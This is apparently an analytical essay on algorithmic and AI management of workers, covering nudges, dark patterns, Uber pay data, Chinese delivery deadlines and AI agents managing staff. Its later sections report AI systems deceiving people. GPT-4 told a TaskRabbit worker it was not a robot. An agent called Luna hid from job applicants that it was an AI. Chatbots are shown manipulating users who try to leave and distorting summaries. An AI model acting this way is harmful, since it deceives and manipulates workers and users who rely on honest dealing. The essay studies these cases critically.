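The message has a larger effect than the pay rise in the published figures, but a smaller one in the corrected or complete figures. The government trials are probably the better guide to what an ordinary message achieves at scale, because they include the failures. But government agencies mostly send letters and emails about matters such as benefits and unpaid bills, and they must be able to defend these messages publicly. A platform can try many more messages on the same people, and fewer outsiders will see them.

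### Small averages and susceptible people

An average effect of 1.4 points can combine a large effect on a few people with a small opposite effect on the rest. Suppose a message makes a tenth of couriers 20 points more likely to accept an order but irritates the others, who become about 0.7 points less likely to accept. The average is still 1.4. If the firm sends the message to everyone, it earns $1.57 per offer, which is less than it would earn by raising pay. If it sends the message only to the susceptible tenth, half of them accept at $5, and it earns $2.50 on each offer to them. It can then raise pay for everybody else.

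*Treatment Targeting by Scaled Behavioral Measurement* (Bauer, Grunewald and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on customers of a German online fashion shop. Across nearly 500,000 visits in autumn 2020, half the visitors saw a banner telling them to secure a discount, and the other half saw one telling them not to lose the same discount. The wording made no detectable difference to average revenue.

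The researchers also measured loss aversion in 582 of the visitors. Each received a voucher for 15% off and could keep it or gamble it for an even chance of a 5% voucher or a bigger one, worth 20%, 25% or 30%. Someone who turns down a generous gamble is more likely to be loss-averse. The researchers then trained a program to predict these choices from data that websites collect automatically, such as the visitor's browser, device and rough location.

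Among the 43% of visitors whom the program classed as loss-averse, the warning about losing the discount raised revenue by about 4%. Among the rest, it lowered revenue by about 3%. Weighted by the size of the groups, the two effects cancel almost exactly:

0.431 × 3.98% − 0.569 × 2.89% ≈ 0.07%

Bauer and colleagues estimate from the experiment's records, without testing the policy live, that showing the warning only to the first group would raise total revenue by 1.6%. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but neither group's own effect quite reaches significance. Their range of 1.4% to 1.8% understates the uncertainty because it comes from averaging over repeated draws from the same data. Visitors classed as loss-averse also spent about 15% more than the others even with the ordinary banner, so the program may have detected something else about them, such as how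 much they wanted to buy.

This experiment is partly evidence against the claim that systems can learn people's weaknesses from data. Bauer and colleagues also tried a method that used no theory of loss aversion and only looked for visitors who responded well to the warning. Even with data from about 250,000 visits, it found no targeting rule that brought a statistically significant gain. The successful program relied on economists to specify which weakness to look for.

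A labour platform is in a much stronger position than this shop because it deals with the same people repeatedly. To detect a 20-point effect on one courier, it would need about 93 offers with the message and 93 without, which would take about ten nights at 20 offers a night. Among 1,000 couriers, 100 of them susceptible, the test would correctly identify about 80 and wrongly pick out about 20 others. The platform wouldn't need to know anything about the couriers' browsers or why the message worked.

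### Framing and money in trials on workers

Hossain and List (2012), in *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, tested loss framing at a Chinese electronics manufacturer. Some workers were told that they would earn a bonus if they met a production target, and others that the bonus was already theirs but they would lose it if they missed the target. The bonus raised productivity under both descriptions. For teams, describing it as a possible loss added about another 1%, and the effect didn't fade during the experiment.

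A one per cent gain is equivalent to about five extra minutes of work in an eight-hour shift. That is worth having for a factory owner, since changing the wording costs nothing, but it is a small influence on workers. The wording also couldn't replace the money, because workers have to be offered a bonus before they can fear losing it. At the American car dealerships mentioned earlier, however, a similar scheme seems to have reduced sales.

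*Pay, Pat, and Clawback* (Yaraghi, Ramesh and Tayi, 2025) is a closer match for couriers. The researchers ran 12 trials with a large on-demand platform to find out what would make workers take part more. They used micro-randomisation, which repeatedly assigns incentives at random, so that the same person gets different ones at different times.

According to an account from the University at Buffalo (2024), money and non-monetary rewards, such as digital badges for good work, both increased participation when the platform offered them separately. When it offered them together, the badge weakened the effect of the money. Ramesh attributes this to gig workers being poorly paid and feeling short-changed by praise. Since they got the bonus as well, this explanation makes sense only if they took the badge as a sign that the bonus should have been bigger.

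Loss framing made the non-monetary rewards more effective but not the monetary ones, a result that Yaraghi and colleagues contrast with findings from traditional workplaces. For example, a courier might keep riding to avoid losing a gold badge, but the threat of losing a bonus would motivate her no more than the chance to earn one.

If these results hold on other platforms, AI managers may be more worrying on the platforms least willing to pay bonuses, because those platforms have the most to gain from psychological tricks. Badges and praise would make bonuses less effective, so a system with a generous bonus budget has little reason to add them. But a system with no budget can gain something by awarding a badge and more by threatening to take it away.

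None of these trials clearly shows how much money it would take to match the effect of framing. So far, money reliably has an effect when workers see it as a reward for doing more, while the effect of framing is small at the factory, negative at the dealerships, and dependent on the type of reward at the platform. A company that applied one frame to its whole workforce would be taking a risk that it might avoid by testing frames on each worker separately.

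### Dark patterns from chatbots

In the trials so far, people wrote the messages. An AI manager built on a language model would write its own, so it matters whether such models produce dark patterns with little or no prompting. To test this, Kran and colleagues wrote prompts designed to draw out six kinds of bad behaviour, had language models write more like them, and gave all 660 prompts to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three of the 14 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged the answers.

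| Category | What counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Writing misinformation or advice for crimes | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
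| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to agree with the user | 13% |

The average across categories was 48%. The prompts were written to provoke the behaviour, so this figure doesn't show how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary conversations. Harmful generation also isn't really a dark pattern, since the user has asked for the text. Kran and colleagues go too far in concluding that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products, because a test of what models write can't show what anyone intended.

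Models' average rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, and their rates for user retention ranged from 41% to 97%. Models from the same company tended to score alike. These results suggest that a developer's training choices matter a lot, though the models all date from 2024 or earlier. The judging may also have been biased, because Gemini rated brand bias in Google's models lower than the other judges did.

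Sneaking could harm workers. If an AI manager summarises couriers' complaints for the company's staff and turns "I was too tired to ride safely" into "courier requests flexible hours", the courier may never find out why nobody replied. The test can't be used to estimate how often this would happen on a labour platform. Its categories mostly reflect the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions, and Kran and colleagues expect other patterns elsewhere, such as nagging from models that send phone notifications.

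### When a user says goodbye

The nearest consumer parallel to a courier logging off is a user leaving a companion app. These apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and they earn more from advertising, subscriptions and other purchases when conversations last longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what the chatbots write when a user tries to leave.

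In three sets of real conversations with software, people said goodbye in between 11% and 23% of conversations, and the share rose with the length of the conversation. A labour platform has an even clearer signal that someone is about to leave, because a courier who wants to stop has to tell the app.

They then audited six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell, and two of the researchers classified the chatbot's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, others claimed to need the user, and a few ignored the farewell. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts.

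The audit can't distinguish between three possible causes of a manipulative message. A company might have written instructions to keep users talking, or trained its model on data that rewarded long conversations. Some of the apps also let users create the characters, so a clingy reply might come from a character that a user wrote to be clingy.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 people chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The bot gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an imaginary exchange with the same manipulative replies, or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

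| Reply to the farewell | Average seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that the bot has one more thing to say | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint about an unanswered question | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to exist only for the user | 42 | 70 |

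The hint kept people in the conversation about six times as long as the neutral goodbye. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times is closer to the increase in messages sent, from an average of 0.23 to 3.6. People who saw the hint stayed out of curiosity, not out of guilt or because they expected to enjoy it. The other replies made people angry enough to write back, usually briefly. In a sample of those who wrote again, 75% repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including to the bot that had described grabbing their arm.

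These effects are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. The researchers paid people $0.17 for each extra minute, without telling them beforehand, so the extra 82 seconds came to about 23 cents. Part of the effect is also almost automatic, since anyone told that there is one more thing will wait to hear it. A courier can't deliver a meal in 82 seconds, so the value to a platform would be the chance to show her an order while it still has her attention.

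In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the trick did not need an established relationship. A courier on her first night might be as easy to delay as one who has used the app for a year, though a ten-minute difference is weak evidence about the effect of a year's use. The trick should lose its effect with repetition, because by the third night a new courier would know that the "one more thing" is always another delivery.

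The people in these experiments could leave a rude or needy chatbot without losing anything, but a courier may reply because she suspects that ignoring the system will count against her when it assigns tomorrow's orders. On the other hand, she wants to go home, and an app with a log-off button doesn't prompt politeness the way a chatbot does, though an AI manager that texts her every day might.

The two columns of the table also show how the choice of objective would affect which tricks a system keeps. A system scored on how many minutes people spend on the app tonight would rank the hint first and the grabbed arm second. A system scored on whether people are still using the app next year would probably drop the grabbed arm, which makes them want to quit, but it would have no reason to drop the hint. People rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them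 any more inclined to leave, much as Luguri and Strahilevitz found with mild dark patterns. Scoring an AI manager over a longer period might therefore end the crude tricks used on couriers but keep the ones they don't mind enough to resist.

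## What labour platforms show

Most of what outsiders know about how platforms treat their workers comes from surveys, interviews with drivers and couriers, and trip records that drivers have obtained from the companies. Uber is the best-documented company.

### Uber's nudges and what came after them

*How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons*, Noam Scheiber's 2017 investigation for the New York Times, reported that drivers who tried to log off saw a message that they were a few dollars short of some round figure, much like the courier's message about $150. The app also gave drivers badges and offered them the next trip before they had finished the current one. Some male managers texted drivers under female names, hoping for a better response. Shen's (2017) summary for Fortune, *Uber Is Using Psychological Tricks to Influence Its Drivers*, reported that Uber had employed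 hundreds of social scientists and data scientists to experiment with such techniques.

Of these four practices, the false names were plain deception, but the queued trips may have helped drivers, since Uber didn't pay them for waiting. The queue also made it easier to keep driving than to stop. Uber answered, correctly, that drivers could stop at the tap of a button, but we don't know from that how many would have stopped without the prompt. Scheiber's work is strong evidence that people at Uber designed tricks and much weaker evidence about how well the tricks worked.

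Rosenblat and Stark (2016) spent nine months studying Uber drivers for *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*. They found that the company had a lot of indirect control over people it described as entrepreneurs, and concluded that this control depended on Uber knowing far more than its drivers did. For example, a driver whose map shows that an area is busy can't check whether it is, or how many other drivers are already heading there.

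Uber has since changed how it pays drivers. In 2022 it began to extend "upfront fares" to many American cities. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) explains that drivers now see the fare and the destination before they accept a trip, which many had asked for. Uber said that this gave drivers more control, and that they would earn less on long trips but more on short ones. Some drivers said that they mostly earned less. Drivers could also no longer work out the fare from time and distance, so they knew less about how Uber set it.

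Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) is the most detailed recent account of American platforms. It draws on company policies and interviews with 95 workers between 2021 and 2023, so some of what the workers describe may have changed.

| Company | How it sets pay | How it rewards or pressures workers |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | A fare for each trip, from a formula it doesn't fully disclose | Bonuses for busy areas and for completing a set number of trips; top-tier drivers can choose their area for two hours a day |
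| Lyft | A similar fare for each trip | "Bonus Zones" and "Ride Challenges"; top-tier drivers can more often ask for trips towards a destination |
| DoorDash | By time, distance and "desirability", or by the hour for active time only | A pilot scheme offers the best-paid orders first to couriers with high acceptance rates; those on hourly pay may decline one offer an hour |
| Amazon Flex | A flat rate of $18 to $25 an hour | Four standings, from "Fantastic" to "At-Risk", that affect the choice of shifts and can cost a driver her account |

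Most of these rules influence workers through money and access to work. A DoorDash courier in the pilot scheme gets top priority if she accepts 70% of offers, completes 95% of the orders she accepts, keeps a customer rating of 4.7 and makes 100 deliveries in 30 days. She can read these conditions, so the scheme looks more like an incentive than a trick. But it also raises the cost of each refusal by an amount she can't easily calculate, because she doesn't know how much better the priority orders will be.

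One Uber driver in San Francisco could choose between bonuses of $150 for 50 trips in four days, $205 for 60, and $270 for 70. The bonus averages $3 a trip for the first 50, $5.50 for the next ten, and $6.50 for the last ten. But Uber pays the bonus only when the driver reaches the target, so the seventieth trip is worth at least $65 on top of its fare. Another driver told Human Rights Watch that he accepted trips with pickups 20 minutes away as a deadline approached.

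He may have been right to accept them at that stage. A courier in Portland faced the same problem. DoorDash had promised her $600 for making 250 deliveries in two months. One order paid her $10 for a 60-mile round trip. At the American tax authority's rate of 56 cents a mile, the driving cost her $33.60, so she lost $23.60 before counting her time. Taking the order would still have made sense if it had been the last one she needed to reach 250. Her bigger mistake, if she made one, was to pursue the bonus without knowing what the deliveries would be like. Human Rights Watch calculated from her records that she earned $14.04 an hour with the bonus, barely above the local minimum wage, and $8.50 without it.

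Drivers have also reported since 2016 that they drove to an area with higher fares and found the bonus gone. One accused Uber of psychological manipulation. But a bonus can also disappear because demand falls while the driver is on the way, or because enough other drivers arrive to meet it. To show that Uber was baiting drivers, one would need to know what it was forecasting when it displayed the map.

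Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* describes companies outside the United States that similarly control workers' earnings while classifying them as contractors, including Delivery Hero's subsidiaries in the Middle East and North Africa. The organisation's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026) reports that platforms' software still sets pay, assigns tasks and suspends people, often without a real way to appeal.

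### How riders' speed shortened their own deadlines

Chinese food-delivery apps offer the clearest example of software learning to put more pressure on workers. The magazine Renwu investigated them for six months and published *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* in September 2020. The original link got 3.16 million views on the social network Weibo alone, according to Chuang (2020), which translated the article into English.

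The two main companies were Meituan and Ele.me. According to Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020), Meituan began using software in 2015 to replace the people who coordinated its delivery stations. The software planned deliveries using restaurants' locations, food preparation times and riders' speeds. Riders raced to meet its time limits, and the software then used their delivery times to set shorter limits.

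As a hypothetical example, suppose riders get 40 minutes for a route. They lose money if they are late, so they aim to arrive 5% early, in 38 minutes. The software calculates that recent deliveries normally took 38 minutes and makes that the new limit. Riders now aim for about 36 minutes. After six such updates, the limit is a little over 29 minutes.

No single rider can stop this. If she slows down, she is penalised, and her one delivery barely changes the average. The riders as a group would be better off if everyone slowed down, but each has good reason to hurry.

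The software also records how long a delivery took, but not how the rider made it. One rider told Renwu that he rode against the traffic on almost every order, which saved five minutes each time. Another estimated that he would complete only half as many orders if he obeyed the traffic rules. If a program learns from delivery times, these illegal shortcuts lower its estimate of how long a route takes, even if nobody at the company decided that riders should break the law.

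The pressure on the riders was closer to a threat, with a real penalty behind it. It was not manipulation in the sense of exploiting a weakness or a false belief, because the riders knew what was happening to them. For AI managers generally, the case suggests that a system which learns from workers' behaviour can make their work worse without learning any psychology, just by treating what people did under pressure as what they can normally do.

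Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) says the industry's average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than three years before, but it is less certain how much of that change came from this loop. In the newspaper column *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈* (2020), Huang, an accounting professor in Hong Kong, blames machine learning above all but also mentions the growing number of riders. With more riders on the road, one of them is more likely to be near the restaurant, which saves time without anyone riding faster.

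The evidence on accidents has a similar gap. According to police figures cited by Renwu, a delivery rider was killed or injured in Shanghai every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. But the number of riders was rising quickly, so the figures don't show whether each rider's risk increased. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had studied riders since 2017, told the magazine that shorter delivery times were definitely the most important cause of accidents.

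Both companies reacted within days. Ele.me announced a button that would let customers agree to wait another five or ten minutes, and 21st Century's *Lightening the load* (2020) reports that this made the controversy worse. The company had set the deadline, but the button made any extension depend on the customer's goodwill. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility. In the invented example, eight minutes added once to the limit would disappear after about five updates, because the rule would keep shortening the limit.

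In July 2021 Chinese regulators told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" as their standard for riders and to choose moderate targets instead. That November, more than a dozen riders told the news agency AFP that little had changed (Seow and Zhang, 2021). One had just lost half of his pay for a delivery because the app wrongly recorded him as late. The delivery platform Meituan later said that it would phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of 2025. If it also removes the other penalties for lateness, such as giving late riders fewer orders, riders should have less reason to rush.

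Meituan also defended itself in a statement to The Nation for *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*. It said it had created millions of jobs, provided safety training, required insurance and used technology such as smart scooters and headsets to make deliveries safer, but these points do not address how it calculated the deadlines.

### What drivers' pay records establish

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, argues in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that platforms have changed how workers are paid. Drawing on years of fieldwork with drivers in California, she describes workers who earn different hourly amounts for broadly similar work, under formulas that they can't see and that keep changing. She compares this to gambling, because drivers have to keep accepting trips without knowing what they will earn that day.

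For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) in Oxford collected the records of 258 Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They used records because interviews can't show how a company calculates pay. British data-protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and the researchers used this right to get the records, working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers request their data.

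Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023. Before that, the fare depended on time and distance, and Uber took 25% of it. Afterwards, Uber calculated the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip. It also removed the passenger's fare from drivers' weekly statements and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
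|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting (adjusted for inflation) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting (adjusted for inflation) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Pay per hour, including waiting, for 114 drivers with records from both years | £18.52 | £17.07 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs | £8.47 | £11.70 |

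Drivers pay for fuel, insurance and repairs out of these sums. The first two rows show that most of the fall came from unpaid waiting. Pay per hour of driving fell by 3%, while pay per hour on the app fell by 14%. Among the 114 drivers with records from both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

Uber has said that its average share remained stable, and the records support this. But the share now varies from trip to trip and is largest on expensive ones. Suppose that one passenger pays £10 and another £40. A flat 25% gives Uber £12.50. If it takes 10% of the first fare and 40% of the second, its average share is still 25%, but it keeps £17. In this way, a stable average can go together with a large rise in what Uber earns from each hour of driving. (The comparison in the last row starts in January 2020, so the pandemic may have lowered the earlier figure.)

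Uber told TaxiPoint, a British trade publication, that it did not recognise the figures, and that its UK drivers had taken home over £1 billion between January and March 2025. Divided among about 100,000 drivers, that would be roughly £10,000 each. This doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't account for how many hours the drivers worked or what they spent on their cars.

Binns and colleagues write that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed at the same time. A University of Oxford press release, *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025), nevertheless says that dynamic pricing "has led to" lower earnings. The drivers in the study had also chosen to join a campaign for access to their data, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most.

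In the United States, Len Sherman of Columbia Business School estimated that Uber's share had reached 40% by the third quarter of 2023. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* reports that Uber called his findings "wildly and historically misleading". The British figures are more trustworthy because they came from Uber's own systems, whereas Sherman worked from commercial data and other outside sources.

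### Did Uber tailor pay to each driver?

There are reasons to suspect that platforms use systems that find out how little each driver will accept, which a fall in pay alone would not show. In February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was working on "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences and behaviour. Human Rights Watch found that Uber's privacy notice mentions matching drivers with trips by how likely they are to accept. DoorDash also tries to predict which offers will appeal to which courier.

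Such matching could be good for drivers. If one driver likes airport trips and another hates them, both gain when the first gets those trips. But Columbia University researchers cited by Human Rights Watch worry that the same data would reveal a worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay she would accept. A platform could then offer £9 to a driver who needs money tonight and £11 to one who doesn't. That would exploit the first driver's need for money, which isn't a psychological weakness. If she learned how Uber had arrived at the £9, she might be angry about the price but still endorse her choice.

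The Oxford study doesn't show that Uber does this. Binns and colleagues compared the 21 drivers whose pay rose with the 93 whose pay fell and found no clear difference in hours or years of experience. The drivers whose pay rose tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. Uber might reward drivers for accepting trips, or those drivers may earn more per hour because they spend less time waiting.

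In another part of the study, Binns and colleagues tested whether pay had become unpredictable, and their results also bear on targeting. They trained statistical models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023.

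Binns and colleagues take this collapse as a sign that drivers' experience had lost its value. But their models trained on trips from 2017 and 2019 both scored about 0.83 on trips from 2024, well after the change. If dynamic pricing had made old experience useless, these models should have failed too. Uber changed how it recorded fares in February 2022, so something peculiar to the 2022 data may explain part of the collapse.

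Models trained and tested on trips from the same year also did well after the change, with scores of 0.86 for 2023 and 0.89 for 2024. If the variables describe trips and not drivers, the trip explains most of the variation in pay. Uber could still be tailoring pay to individual drivers with little effect on these scores, because trips differ so much in length. Suppose pay averages £12 a trip with a standard deviation of £8, and half of all drivers get 10% less than the others for identical trips. That difference would account for less than 1% of the total variation, but a driver on the lower rate who earns £30,000 a year would lose more than £3,000.

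A report by the British trade union federation TUC says that dynamic pay works by "continually probing what rates workers will accept". This is plausible, since such probing could raise profits, but the Oxford study that the TUC cites as the most comprehensive evidence doesn't demonstrate it. It is too early to conclude that pay works this way without comparing what two drivers with different histories were offered for the same trip at the same moment, including the offers they refused.

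### Do drivers work to an earnings target?

Uber's prompts about round figures assumed that drivers care about such figures. Economists have argued for almost thirty years about whether they do.

In standard economic theory, a driver should work longer on days when an hour pays more. A driver with a fixed daily target does the opposite. If she wants $150, she needs ten hours at $15 an hour but only six at $25. In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Camerer, Babcock, Loewenstein and Thaler examined taxi drivers' trip sheets and found that drivers tended to work fewer hours on days with higher hourly earnings.

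Henry Farber, an economist at Princeton, doubted the result. One problem is that researchers calculate the hourly wage by dividing the day's income by the hours worked. Suppose a driver earns $200 in ten hours, or $20 an hour. If the sheet lists eight hours by mistake, she seems to have worked a short day at $25 an hour, and if it lists twelve, a long day at about $17. Random mistakes in the hours therefore make drivers seem to work less when wages are higher, just as an income target would.

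Farber therefore looked at each driver's decision to stop or continue after each trip. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), he found that stopping depended mainly on how long drivers had been working, and much less clearly on how much they had earned. Ten years later, in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, he used electronic records from New York's taxis, which removed most of the measurement problem, and found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more.

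Thakral and Tô offered a way to reconcile the findings in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021). They found that drivers are more likely to stop after earning more than usual, but that this effect is strong for recent earnings and weak for earnings from the beginning of the shift. Their explanation is that a driver who has a lucky morning comes to expect a good day, so by the afternoon the extra money no longer makes her feel that she has done enough.

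This seems to me the most persuasive account so far — drivers do have targets, but the targets move during the day.

 

None of these studies tested whether a platform can change a driver's target by prompting them about the next round figure, and neither did Allon and colleagues, who found signs of both targets and inertia.

Workers' earnings targets also give a platform a reason to pay less. A driver who insists on earning $100 a day works ten hours at $10 an hour and twelve and a half at $8. As long as she keeps to her target and doesn't quit, a pay cut gets more work out of her without the platform sending her any message. Human Rights Watch interviewed a grocery shopper for the delivery company Instacart who usually worked 10 to 12 hours a day to reach $100, and in some weeks averaged only $70 for the same hours. She was behind on her rent, so she had good reason for her target and it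 would be wrong to call it a weakness, but it made her as easy to keep at work as an arbitrary target would have.

### What surveys add

In the OECD's survey, many managers who used algorithmic management tools thought their decisions had improved, but many also worried that nobody was clearly accountable for the tools' decisions, or found the tools' logic hard to follow. A manager who can't follow the logic is unlikely to notice if a tool has started to exploit workers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed workers and found that digital monitoring is widespread in the European Union, while software that directs people's work is less common.

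More than half of American platform workers had a poor understanding of how companies set their pay, according to a 2021 Pew Research Center survey cited by Human Rights Watch. In Human Rights Watch's own survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, 65 were fearful or very fearful of losing access to the app, and 40 had lost it at least once. In nearly half of those cases, the company eventually found that the worker had done nothing wrong.

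These 127 people aren't a representative sample, but their answers suggest that a platform wouldn't need to exaggerate the danger to benefit from workers' fear of it. One driver told Binns and colleagues that when no trips came in, he wondered whether the system was ignoring him because he had just rejected two, and felt he had better accept the next one. He would have felt the same pressure even if Uber's software didn't count refusals.

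Surveys are a poor way to detect manipulation. Someone who worked another hour because of a well-timed message may remember the decision as her own, and one who distrusts the company may blame a message that had no effect.

### How workers push back

Workers also study the software. Sun (2019), in *Your order, their labor*, found that Chinese couriers develop what she calls "organic algorithms", their own methods for managing the system and sometimes subverting it. Vasudevan and Chan, in *Gamification and work games* (2022), distinguish two ways Uber drivers respond to the app's game-like features. Some drivers engage in "grinding", a video-game term for repeating a dull task to reach the next level, and so do roughly what Uber wants. Others use the app's rules for their own ends, which the paper calls "oppositional" play.

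It isn't always easy to tell which of the two a worker is doing. Sun told Renwu that riders who speed or ride against traffic are working against the algorithm, because it leaves them no other way to cope. But their faster times also became the data for the next deadline, so what got an individual rider through the evening left riders as a group with less time.

Workers can avoid this problem by acting together. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington switched off their apps together shortly before flights landed. The software registered a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers then logged back in. They exploited a weakness in the pricing system, much as people worry that such systems will exploit weaknesses in workers. The tactic works only if enough drivers in one place trust one another, and a company can change its software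 once it notices.

Strikes put direct pressure on the company. Chinese riders have gone on strike, according to The Nation, but news of labour action there is quickly censored, and the only official union doesn't cover delivery workers nationwide. The smart scooters and headsets mentioned in Meituan's statement would do little for riders who complain about pay or deadlines.

Demanding data is slower, but it gives workers evidence they can use against a company. By pooling their records, the drivers in the Oxford study learned that Uber took a larger share of expensive fares, which none of them could have seen alone. Getting those records often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

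### Why outsiders can rarely tell a designed trick from a learned one

A driver who sees a message about a round figure can't tell whether a product team wrote it, a program selected it for her or a language model composed it. Scheiber could identify tricks that people had designed because people who knew about Uber's methods talked to him. If a program learned a trick on its own, there may be nobody to interview, because no employee decided to use it on that driver.

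Workers' personal data is of limited use for detecting manipulation. Uber typically answered drivers' requests with 40 to 45 files, which include trips and payments but don't show why the software made a particular offer. Human Rights Watch notes that some platforms in the United States let workers request their data but don't tell them how the platforms use it to make decisions. To identify a manipulative tactic that the software had learned, an investigator would need the objective it was trained on, the messages it could have sent, and a record of what it sent to each worker and how the worker responded.

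Even in the Chinese delivery loop, where the software's learning is unusually visible, people's decisions also shaped the deadlines. The software learned the delivery times, but people chose to fine riders for lateness and to base each new time limit on recent deliveries. A company can truthfully say that nobody set a dangerous deadline for a particular route, but its managers built the system that produced the deadline and could read the accident reports.

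Workers could test whether a platform adapts its prompts to each driver's behaviour without the company's help. For two months, a few hundred drivers could save every message from the app. Half of them, chosen at random, would log off whenever the app urged them to reach a round figure, while the other half would always take one more trip. If the app gradually sent more of these prompts to the drivers who gave in, the test would show that a driver's past compliance affects how the platform tries to influence her, though not whether a person wrote that rule or a program learned it.

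## Cases of AI agents that hired or managed people

In 2023, during a test before its release, GPT-4 lied to a worker. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was checking the model for dangerous abilities. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it wasn't, and that a vision impairment made it hard to see the images, and the worker then helped. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes this in a few lines that make the model sound more independent than it was. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, operated the website for the model and asked it to reason aloud. But nobody told GPT-4 to claim a disability. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an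 excuse.

That exchange took a few messages, but since spring 2026, agents built on language models have managed paid staff for months. Their logs contain their messages to workers and often the reasons they gave.

### How Luna hired its staff

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market on 1 April 2026. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the lab signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put an agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. The lab gave Luna $100,000, internet access and a company credit card, and told it to open a store and turn a profit. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said its success was "measured by the store's profitability and brand growth". That objective doesn't include workers'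 welfare, so in theory Luna had a reason to get as much as it could out of its staff.

About a hundred people applied for the jobs, according to *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Luna interviewed 20 of them in video calls of 5 to 15 minutes, with its camera off, and did most of the talking. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience.

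Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna explained that saying so in the job listing would confuse people and "likely deter good applicants". When one applicant remarked that she couldn't see a face, Luna replied that it was an AI and didn't have one. Vedomosti reports that many of the others were still convinced at the end that they had talked to a person.

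This is the clearest case of concealment at Andon Market, and it served the store's goal. A model's account of its own motives may be wrong, but Luna's matches what the theory would predict. Luna left out that it was an AI because applicants might care. Someone who just wanted a job in a shop might not, but someone who would never have agreed to work for software was missing a fact that mattered to them.

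Luna at least admitted to being an AI when the subject came up, whereas GPT-4 had denied it. Two anecdotes from different set-ups can't show that models have become more honest, but they fit the earlier point that honesty training works better against false statements than against true but selective ones.

Luna also made false statements that served no purpose. It told NBC why it had chosen a certain brand of tea, although the shop sells no tea. Moneywise reports that Luna emailed a correction within minutes and admitted that it tends to make up plausible details in conversation. A worker who asked about next month's shifts could get an invented answer too. It would harm her as much as a deliberate lie, but an investigator who found it in the logs would be wrong to call it manipulation, because Luna hadn't been trying to deceive her.

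Luna could also watch the staff through security cameras. After it saw an employee using a phone during a slow hour, it tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook. Workers may well resent this surveillance, but the rule is an open form of control because they can read it.

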